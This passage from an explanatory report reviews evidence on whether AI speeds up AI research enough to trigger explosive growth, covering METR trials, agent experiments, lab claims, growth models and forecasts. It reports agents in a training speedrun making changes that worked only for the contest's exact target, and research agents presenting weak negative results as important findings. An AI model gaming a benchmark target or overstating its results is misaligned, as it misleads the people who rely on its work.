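2. Record which tasks machines complete without help. Count checking, repairs and supervision as separate tasks that people do.
3. Compare the full cost of the machines, including failed attempts and maintenance, with the cost of people who deliver the same quality.
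4. Repeat this every year with the original list of tasks and weights.

The list has to stay the same because people are no longer paid to do a task once it is automated. If the office drew a new sample of paid hours each year, automated tasks would disappear from it, and f would always look close to zero.

The office would need to publish both the share of tasks that machines actually do, which is f in the growth models, and the share they could do at no greater cost than people, which has to reach 100% for full automation as defined here. A wide gap between the two would mean that firms were slow to adopt AI, that laws reserved work for people, or that the economy had too few computers and robots.

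Trials without staff on site could check the results. A warehouse might run for a week with its workers on call, while managers recorded how much output fell and how often they had to send someone in. A week would be too short to test maintenance, since a robot that needs repairs every month could get through the week without one.

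## How strongly AI speeds up AI research

AI companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and look for ways to improve their next models. Researchers call the resulting productivity gain "uplift". Whether this feedback loop is above criticality depends on how much uplift grows each time AI gets a little better. Even if AI makes a laboratory's staff four times as fast, the loop can be far below criticality if the next model adds almost nothing to their speed. Most experiments and company figures measure the uplift from particular models, so economists have to infer how quickly it grows as AI improves.

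### Trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known experiment with AI tools from the first half of 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When allowed to use AI, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

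Developers in one study took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, but believed it had made them faster (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). People can therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask them to estimate the speedup.

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the following results.

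| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero effect. METR also considers the data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it, which are the tasks that would have shown the largest gains. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably kept more people away.

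METR thinks the true speed-up in its trial was probably larger than the raw results suggest. Bowley warns against citing the trial as proof of an 18% speed-up, because METR itself considered the data too compromised to be reliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and finds a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers kept many such tasks out of the experiment, the overall figure is too low.

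Some developers also worked on other things while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, and trials in which each person uses AI for all tasks or for none. The second design would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but those who rely most on AI might refuse to take part.

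Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only programming, which is one part of AI research. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the researcher works only 1.6 times as fast overall.

### Agents that optimise a training program

In another experiment, METR let AI agents work without human help on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than 2 minutes.

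METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) compares what agents and people achieve with the same amount of money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and people do better on larger ones.

To estimate the cost of human progress in the contest, METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and used an AI model to estimate how much work each record had required. Making training 1% faster took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The whole contest took about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. These figures leave out much of the time people spent thinking about ideas or reading others' research.

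METR then gave each agent up to five days and $10,000 to beat a March 2026 record training time of about 86 seconds. The $10,000 had to pay for both the AI model and its experiments.

The apparent gains from the agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were measurement noise. Four newer models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster. At METR's estimate of human costs, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster.

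The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and half of the speed-up from GPT-5.5 was worth keeping. Some changes, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required quality, worked only for the contest's exact target. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", but praised a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found.

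The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120 instead of $3,300. If they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400.

The pattern of the agents' progress is more informative. They found some improvements early and then fewer and fewer, whereas people's cost for each 1% reduction in training time stayed roughly constant as that time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent quickly picks those within its reach and a second copy of the same agent can reach no others. More copies would then add little to research, and progress would depend on more capable agents. If agents' returns stopped falling off faster than people's, the agents would no longer have an expenditure horizon, and METR says AI research would count as automated by many definitions.

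The test leaves out people working with AI, who might do better than either alone. It is also already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

### Agents with an open research question

In the speedrun, the time taken shows whether an idea works, but in other research, people often have to decide for themselves what to measure and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

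One test used two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An AI agent was given the main question of each paper, but not the paper itself, and asked to write its own paper on that question. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference. Since the answers were not yet public, the agent could not have learned them in training or looked them up.

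The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. It did all the engineering without help, but the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both reviewers clearly rejected them.

The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of their budget for using the model.

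Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test for one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software for running the agent. Nearly all the same problems appeared, so they probably didn't come from one particular model or its tools.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the grades were so low that these biases probably do not explain the rejections. Blind peer review is flawed too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

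These results are another reason to doubt that longer time horizons alone will steadily reduce the human share of research. The agents stopped with time and money left, so their main problem was poor judgement about what to do next.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies can observe the research that matters most for the feedback loop, but they use different measures and mostly assess themselves.

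| Reported figure | What it measures | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Share of research work that Claude does under human supervision, August 2026 | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models |
| Fourfold uplift | Researchers' estimates of their own productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, through a staff survey |
| Eight times as much code | Lines of code that each engineer adds per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
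| Automated research intern | Ability to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI |
| No sustained twofold acceleration | Pace of AI progress, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |

To calculate the 26%, Anthropic divided its research into 378 kinds of tasks, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI had automated each one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the company published neither the list of tasks nor their ratings, so outsiders cannot check the result. The share was still below 1% in February 2026.

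The 26% differs from an automation share in the growth models because people still supervise the work. Even if it were an automation share, software research would add only about 0.26 to the sum of loop strengths, assuming returns to research of 1.

The fourfold uplift is even harder to interpret. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that such measures ignore how AI changes what work a company does. A researcher who makes forty charts instead of ten has not necessarily learned four times as much, since the extra thirty may not have been worth making without AI. Measuring the amount of code written has the same problem. A May 2026 METR survey of 349 technical workers found a median self-reported uplift of only 1.4 to 2 times.

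Staff at Anthropic were also more cautious when asked about replacing people. According to METR, only 4 of 18 thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it. In another comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects, in which one bad decision can waste all the later work.

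OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, so its claim about a research intern does not include choosing what to study. Anthropic likewise reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI is speeding up the company's work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

The pace of AI progress is a more direct measure, but other causes can also change it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Anthropic did not release its coding agent, Claude Code, until February 2025, so AI systems doing research probably contributed little to that acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

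According to Globaia's summary of a later review, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly through its help to human researchers.

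METR's range includes values well below 2, so its estimate is compatible with Anthropic's finding of no sustained twofold acceleration. Both describe the current pace of progress and don't show whether it will keep rising.

### How much each new model would have to help

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how much more productive each improvement in AI would have to make research. Their calibration follows a small improvement once round the loop:

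1. A lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because they set the returns to research at 1.
2. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise the index by 0.065 points.
3. The higher score makes research more productive. To produce another 1% of research effort from 0.065 points, each full point must add about 15%, since 1/6.5 is 0.154.

The first step assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second comes from comparing AI models' scores with the computing power used to train them. In that comparison, the index rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, although experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this.

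Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

No study has measured this effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from past progress. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown any productivity uplift from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's researchers have become four times as productive since that release, the average gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate.

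The first row of the table gives their calibration, and the other rows come from simple arithmetic with different assumptions. Loop strength is the gain per point divided by the threshold. Like Burtsev's reproduction number, it has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate.

| Assumption | Gain per point | Threshold | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift, algorithms 3 times as efficient each year | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
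| Twofold uplift | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift, algorithms 10 times as efficient each year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |
| Twofold uplift, algorithms 10 times as efficient each year | 4% | 7% | 0.59 |
| Fourfold uplift in staff work only | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Fourfold uplift, all of it in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% | 1.13 |

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, would raise the returns to research to 2.1 and put the loop above criticality. But this estimate fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. At 6.5 points per unit of the logarithm, tenfold progress would add 15 points a year to the index even without more computing power. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points, and some of that gain presumably came from larger training runs. Either algorithms improved less than tenfold a year, or each improvement added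 less to the index than assumed. The second possibility would raise the threshold again.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that research also requires computers for experiments, and AI that helps the staff does not supply more of them. If staff account for a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution is 1, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, and the gain per point falls to 3%.

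The last row shows why the calibration is weak evidence about the newest models. The 9% is an average over 16 points, but AI may have helped much more over the later points than over the earlier ones. METR's 2025 trial even found that AI slowed developers down. If the entire fourfold uplift came from the last 8 points, the recent gain would be 17% per point, slightly above the threshold. A twofold uplift over the same 8 points would give only 9%.

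The software loop therefore appears to be below criticality. It would cross the threshold only if the company's high estimate of uplift were right and either algorithmic progress were very fast or uplift had recently jumped. In a note for METR, two members of the team call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop.

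The calibration also leaves out the feedback loops through chips and company revenue, which could help push the total above 1 over a longer period.

### Efficiency and capability measured separately

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a model that requires AI to become cheaper to run fast enough and to take over human research tasks fast enough. The paper estimates each rate from published data and does not use any company's estimate of uplift.

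The paper estimates efficiency by combining four measures of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls. It gives half the weight to the first measure below and a sixth to each of the others. The returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, whose number multiplies by about 2.4 each year. The returns for the individual measures are calculated here from the paper's growth rates.

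| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

The first measure is closest to the quantity in the model, because the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running AI rather than training it, but it covers few AI models and less than two years. The fourth measure would almost completely rule out an explosion in software.

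If computing power for experiments counts as a research input alongside staff, research effort has grown faster and the average returns fall to 0.8. The main estimate of 1.07 is only just above the threshold, so reasonable changes in assumptions can put it on either side.

The capability estimate uses 96 tasks that METR timed skilled people completing. The paper weights the tasks by their length and assumes that the pattern continues for longer ones. It estimates that each doubling of AI's time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still requires people. It attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power, which would not grow during an explosion in software alone. The resulting estimated returns are 3.45, far above the threshold.

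This depends on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If one fits the same pattern to tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work. By simple arithmetic, the returns then fall to about 1.4 if the other values stay the same. That is still enough if AI can do the research tasks within its time horizon, but the failed projects in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are a reason to doubt that it can.

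Both conditions hold in 49% of the paper's simulated cases. The paper warns against reading this share as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on assumptions about uncertain data. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

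The paper gives more support for an explosion than Cunningham and colleagues' calibration does, but the two do not directly contradict each other. The calibration estimates how strong the loop has been since early 2025, while the paper's conditions apply to the long run, when AI has already taken over most research tasks. If past trends in capability and efficiency continue, a loop that is weak while AI does a small part of the work can later become strong enough for an explosion.

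This model leaves out the computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely. But it may also understate how much an AI that chooses research directions better than any person would help, because it represents that advantage only as greater efficiency at the task.

### Data that would settle the estimate

The most useful missing number is how quickly AI becomes more efficient. Estimates vary widely, partly because companies have published little since 2024 about the computing power behind their models. If companies released these figures for both small and large models, researchers could find out how much progress depends on scale. Researchers would also need to know how much computing power successive models need to run at the same level of performance, because prices change for reasons other than efficiency.

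Companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much is spent running these systems. The budget shares show how much total research effort rises when AI makes one part of it more productive.

Measuring how much better AI speeds up research requires an experiment inside an AI company. For example, the company could randomly assign its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others, give them all the same computing power for experiments, and compare their progress after a few months. If the models were five index points apart, a gain of 9% per point would make the teams with the newer model about 1.5 times as productive. At the threshold of 15% per point, they would be about 2.2 times as productive. METR's trials suggest that differences this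 large would be measurable, as long as teams could not choose their model or withhold projects from the experiment.

Such an experiment should measure progress partly by whether improvements hold up in larger models, because agents in the speedrun easily found tricks that worked only for one target. Some teams should also work without AI, and some agents without people, so that the company could see whether AI was mainly assisting researchers or could continue the work on its own.

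The experiment would have to be repeated with later models, because a gain of 9% per point today could become 15% in a year, especially if AI learns to do the parts of research that currently delay the rest.

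## What simulations and expert forecasts project

The strength of the feedback loops determines whether growth becomes explosive, but not how soon. Economists estimate the timing by simulating whole economies, which requires further assumptions about investment, computing power and how fast technology improves at the start. Their results range from infinite output within six years to average growth of about 6% a year over two decades.

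### Dates for an explosion

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate the economic model behind their condition for explosive growth, starting from recent trends in AI progress. The loop strengths in the table follow from the weights given earlier.

| Tasks that machines take over | Strength of all loops | Years until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |
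| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |

The years count from when machines take over these tasks, so they are not calendar forecasts. Although its loops are weaker than those in the row above, the economy in the last row explodes first, probably because software starts with much faster progress. In the calibration, software efficiency roughly doubles each year, while productivity in the rest of the economy grows by little more than 1%.

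A single equation shows how much the starting rate matters. Let technology start at A = 1 and follow dA/dt = g × A^p, where g is the initial growth rate and p is above 1. It reaches infinity after

t* = 1 / (g × (p − 1))

In economies equally far above criticality (p = 1.5), that takes 2 years if technology initially grows by 100% a year, 20 years at 10% and 100 years at 2%.

The simulation also assumes very high investment rates, which make the projected dates earlier because several of the loops depend on buildings, machines and computers. Suppose an economy's capital is worth three times its yearly output and 7% of it wears out each year. Investing 21% of output only replaces what wears out, while investing 60% makes the stock grow by 13% a year. Appendix C of the paper contains a slower variant.

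Two assumptions discussed earlier shorten the dates further. The first is that tasks can easily replace one another, and the second is that no loop has a minimum duration. But if a chip plant took two years to build, an economy could build only three successive generations of plants in six years.

### GATE: automation that spreads with computing power

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set the automation shares in advance. In GATE, a model built by Epoch AI, the share of tasks that AI can do grows with the supply of computing power. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop with three steps:

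1. The economy invests in chips, data centres and research on hardware and software. This raises effective computing power, meaning the number of operations adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Some of this computing power trains AI systems, which can then do more kinds of tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks.
3. Digital workers, people, capital and natural resources produce output, and part of the output pays for the next round of investment.

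An imaginary planner decides how much to invest, with the aim of giving a typical household the best consumption over its lifetime.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year when AI can do roughly 50% to 70% of them. They call any growth above 30% a year explosive, even if output never becomes infinite.

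These rates are surprisingly high for a model in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another (the default elasticity of substitution is about 0.6). The formulas given earlier imply that automating 30% of tasks could raise total labour input at most 2.5-fold, even with unlimited digital workers and all human workers moving to the remaining tasks. Growth of 20% a year would use up that gain in about five years. The high growth rate at 30% automation therefore lasts only if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

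Potlogea and Ho also tested three obstacles together: AI developers captured only part of the benefits of their research, investors thought there was a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lost their tasks did not move to others. With all three, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it passed 30% a year only around full automation.

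GATE's least realistic result is that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of its output. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, implies that actual investment in computing was about 0.2% of output. Potlogea and Ho attribute the model's figure to the size of the potential gain, since the world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour. Adding the first two obstacles to the model reduces the figure only to about 15% of output. They suspect that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may know something the model leaves out.

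The model also assumes that software can replace people at every task without robots. Epoch AI says in its announcement that this is one cause of unrealistic predictions. With default settings, GATE projects world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI stresses in its guide that the results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

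GATE permits very fast growth, but its limits on hardware efficiency and on the energy and heat involved in computing are inconsistent with growth that reaches infinity. It also rules out an explosion in software alone, because research in the model costs money, so much faster software research needs a much larger economy. Potlogea and Ho calculate that improving software by several orders of magnitude within a year would require the economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year.

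GATE is a poor guide to a fully automated economy. Training in the model mainly serves to increase the share of tasks that AI can do, so it stops once that share reaches 100%, although real AI systems might go on to do things that people cannot.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only assists people and makes each researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI agents produce goods and do research without people, and each agent does the work of 1 to 10 people in production or 1 to 20 in research.

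The number of agents equals the stock of computing hardware multiplied by the number of agents each unit can run. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the period from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges.

| Scenario | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
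| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few extreme runs raise the average for Agent World. At the median growth rates, its output in 2045 would be only about 1.7 times that of Tool World. In 2% of the runs, Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World, because it had few agents and they were not very productive.

Sytsma acknowledges that the gap between the two worlds follows partly from their definitions, since the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The size of the gap depends mostly on how many agents a unit of hardware can run, and the highest value tried is 1,000 times the lowest. The share of output that society invests in computing, which ranges from 0.3% to 10%, has the second-largest effect. Sytsma classes the evidence for the investment share as limited and the number of agents per unit as highly speculative.

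In runs where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, the economy is growing much faster by 2045 than in Tool World, by 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year in different passages of the study. Where agents are less than a quarter of researchers, the advantage is small. Sytsma concludes that most of the benefits come only once research is almost completely automated. However, cheap and plentiful agents would both make up a larger share of researchers and raise factory output, so the pattern doesn't show that replacing the last human researchers causes the faster growth.

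Agent World's equations allow explosive growth because machines supply labour for both production and research, and no natural resource is scarce. Sytsma describes the fastest runs as economic singularities, but most runs are still far from one when the simulation ends in 2045. Growth cannot become explosive in Tool World because its workforce grows only with the human population.

### Why the models disagree

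| | Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | GATE | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks machines can do | A fixed share | A share that grows with computing power | All tasks |
| Progress in chips and software | Speeds up as machines do more of the research | Speeds up as the economy spends more on research | Follows a preset path |
| Progress in other technology | Included | Left out | Included |
| Investment | Very high | 24% of output in AI at first | 0.3% to 10% of output in computing |
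| Infinite output at a finite date | Yes, above the threshold | No | Possible in principle |

Agent World grows slowly compared with the other two mainly because it leaves out the strongest feedback loop, in which AI research on chips makes computing cheaper. The price of computing instead falls by a fixed 15% a year, reaching 4% of its 2025 level by 2045, regardless of how many agents there are or how much research they do. Hardware research accounts for 5 of the total of about 7.5 in the sum for a fully automated economy.

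Sytsma's setting for how quickly ideas become harder to find corresponds to an r of about 2, six times the 0.32 that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use for research outside AI, so pessimism about research does not explain the difference. If 0.32, the better-known estimate, is right, this setting makes Agent World's growth too high. Its average of 5.8% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for a fully automated economy.

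All three models also assume that automation succeeds, and show what would follow. They don't estimate the probability that machines will become able to do certain work, so that estimate has to come from people.

### Odds that each loop is strong enough

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated how likely AI progress is to accelerate once AI does all the work of improving AI. By acceleration, they mean that each advance comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes less time than the one before. The last column shows what the combined odds would be if the loops were independent and any one were enough for acceleration.

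| Loops | Their odds | Odds if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | |
| Chip technology | 65% | |
| Chip production | 80% | |
| Software and chip technology | 75% | 82.5% |
| All three | 90% | 96.5% |

Their combined odds are lower than those in the last column because the same facts could weaken several loops. For example, if experiments limit research so much that intelligence adds little, all three loops would be weaker.

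The odds for chip technology come from a series of rough adjustments to r. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start with an r of 5 and reduce it to 3, because they assume that thinking and design account for only 60% of the inputs to hardware research. They then double it to 6, since better chips can also train more capable AI, and lower it to 4 to allow for harder discoveries in the future. Finally, they subtract an unspecified amount because experts expect current chip designs to approach physical limits, which still leaves r well above 1.

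These odds are the judgements of three authors in what they call a rough research note, not survey results. They set aside laws and other limits that people might impose, so they consider the overall chance of acceleration lower. Their odds also don't specify how long the acceleration would last, so a burst that ended after a few doublings would count.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive economic growth by 2100, meaning growth far above historical rates, at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. The odds are below 90% partly because Erdil and Besiroglu account for regulation and physical limits, and because AI could improve rapidly without the rest of the economy keeping up.

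### Forecasts of faster AI research

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. With groups this small, one or two different participants could have changed the figures noticeably.

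Even if technological progress became three times faster, it could still fall short of being self-sustaining. The forecast is about how large a speed-up would be, while Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give odds on whether speed-ups would continue.

METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes a threefold acceleration by 2029 seem less unlikely than it did in 2025. But the estimate covers only one company and only well-specified tasks.

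In September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. Those who work at AI companies have unusually good access to evidence, but also a stake in how powerful people think AI is. More than 20 researchers tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to press coverage that month.

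The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September 2026. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, higher test scores and longer time horizons have not yet brought matching gains in actual research.

Neither argument settles whether the loop is above criticality, since progress can be fast below that threshold and slow just above it. Naam's objection is strongest against the extrapolations, because if results on real research do not follow the trend on tests, that trend is a poor basis for predicting the automation of research.

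In interviews with 25 AI researchers, those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to keep more of their systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they did, outside forecasters would have less evidence about how fast research was moving.

### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the most detailed recent survey of economic forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

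The participants forecast US economic growth for 2030 and 2050, first without conditions and then for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030:

- Slow: AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
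- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The instructions to participants also included a reminder that regulation or slow adoption could keep companies from using these abilities.

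The median economist forecast growth of 2% a year by 2050 in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the AI experts' median for the rapid scenario was higher, at 5.3%. The US economy grew by about 4% a year in the boom after the Second World War. Even the AI experts' 5.3% is slightly below the average for Agent World and far below GATE's results.

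The median unconditional forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, although economists on average gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. They expected adoption delays, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages to slow growth. They also gave weight to the fact that even the most important past technologies took decades to change the whole economy.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about AI's long-run economic effects came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than of how fast AI will improve. Economists' forecasts varied much more when they assumed the rapid scenario than when they assumed no particular scenario, so there is a good deal of uncertainty around the median of 3.5%.

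The rapid scenario falls short of full automation because AI surpasses people at most tasks, not all. If the remaining tasks limit output, that difference could be enough to hold growth to 3.5% instead of 30%. The survey also did not ask whether growth would keep rising as technology improved. It is good evidence that economists do not expect explosive growth from very capable AI by 2050, but it contains no forecast for an economy in which machines do all the work.

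The participants may also have anchored too closely on familiar growth rates. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the researchers suggest this as one possible reason the forecasts are so far below those of some growth models. A forecaster who starts from 2% and adjusts upwards will rarely reach 30%, whatever the scenario describes.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

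The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent test results that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. The panel regularly collects predictions from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters.

This gives some reason to expect that AI will be able to do particular tasks sooner than forecast. It is weaker evidence about growth, because participants in the economists' survey disagreed mostly about what happens after AI has acquired these abilities. Economic simulations have also produced projections that were too high, as GATE did with its $25 trillion of investment.

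Superforecasters' track records may not help much with either question. Researchers first identified superforecasters in tournaments on geopolitical events, where they could learn from frequent results and draw on many similar cases. No economy has automated all its work, so nobody has a track record of predicting what follows. People can check the METR pilot's forecasts in 2029 and the economists' first growth forecasts in 2030, but by then companies may have automated much of the research those forecasts concern.
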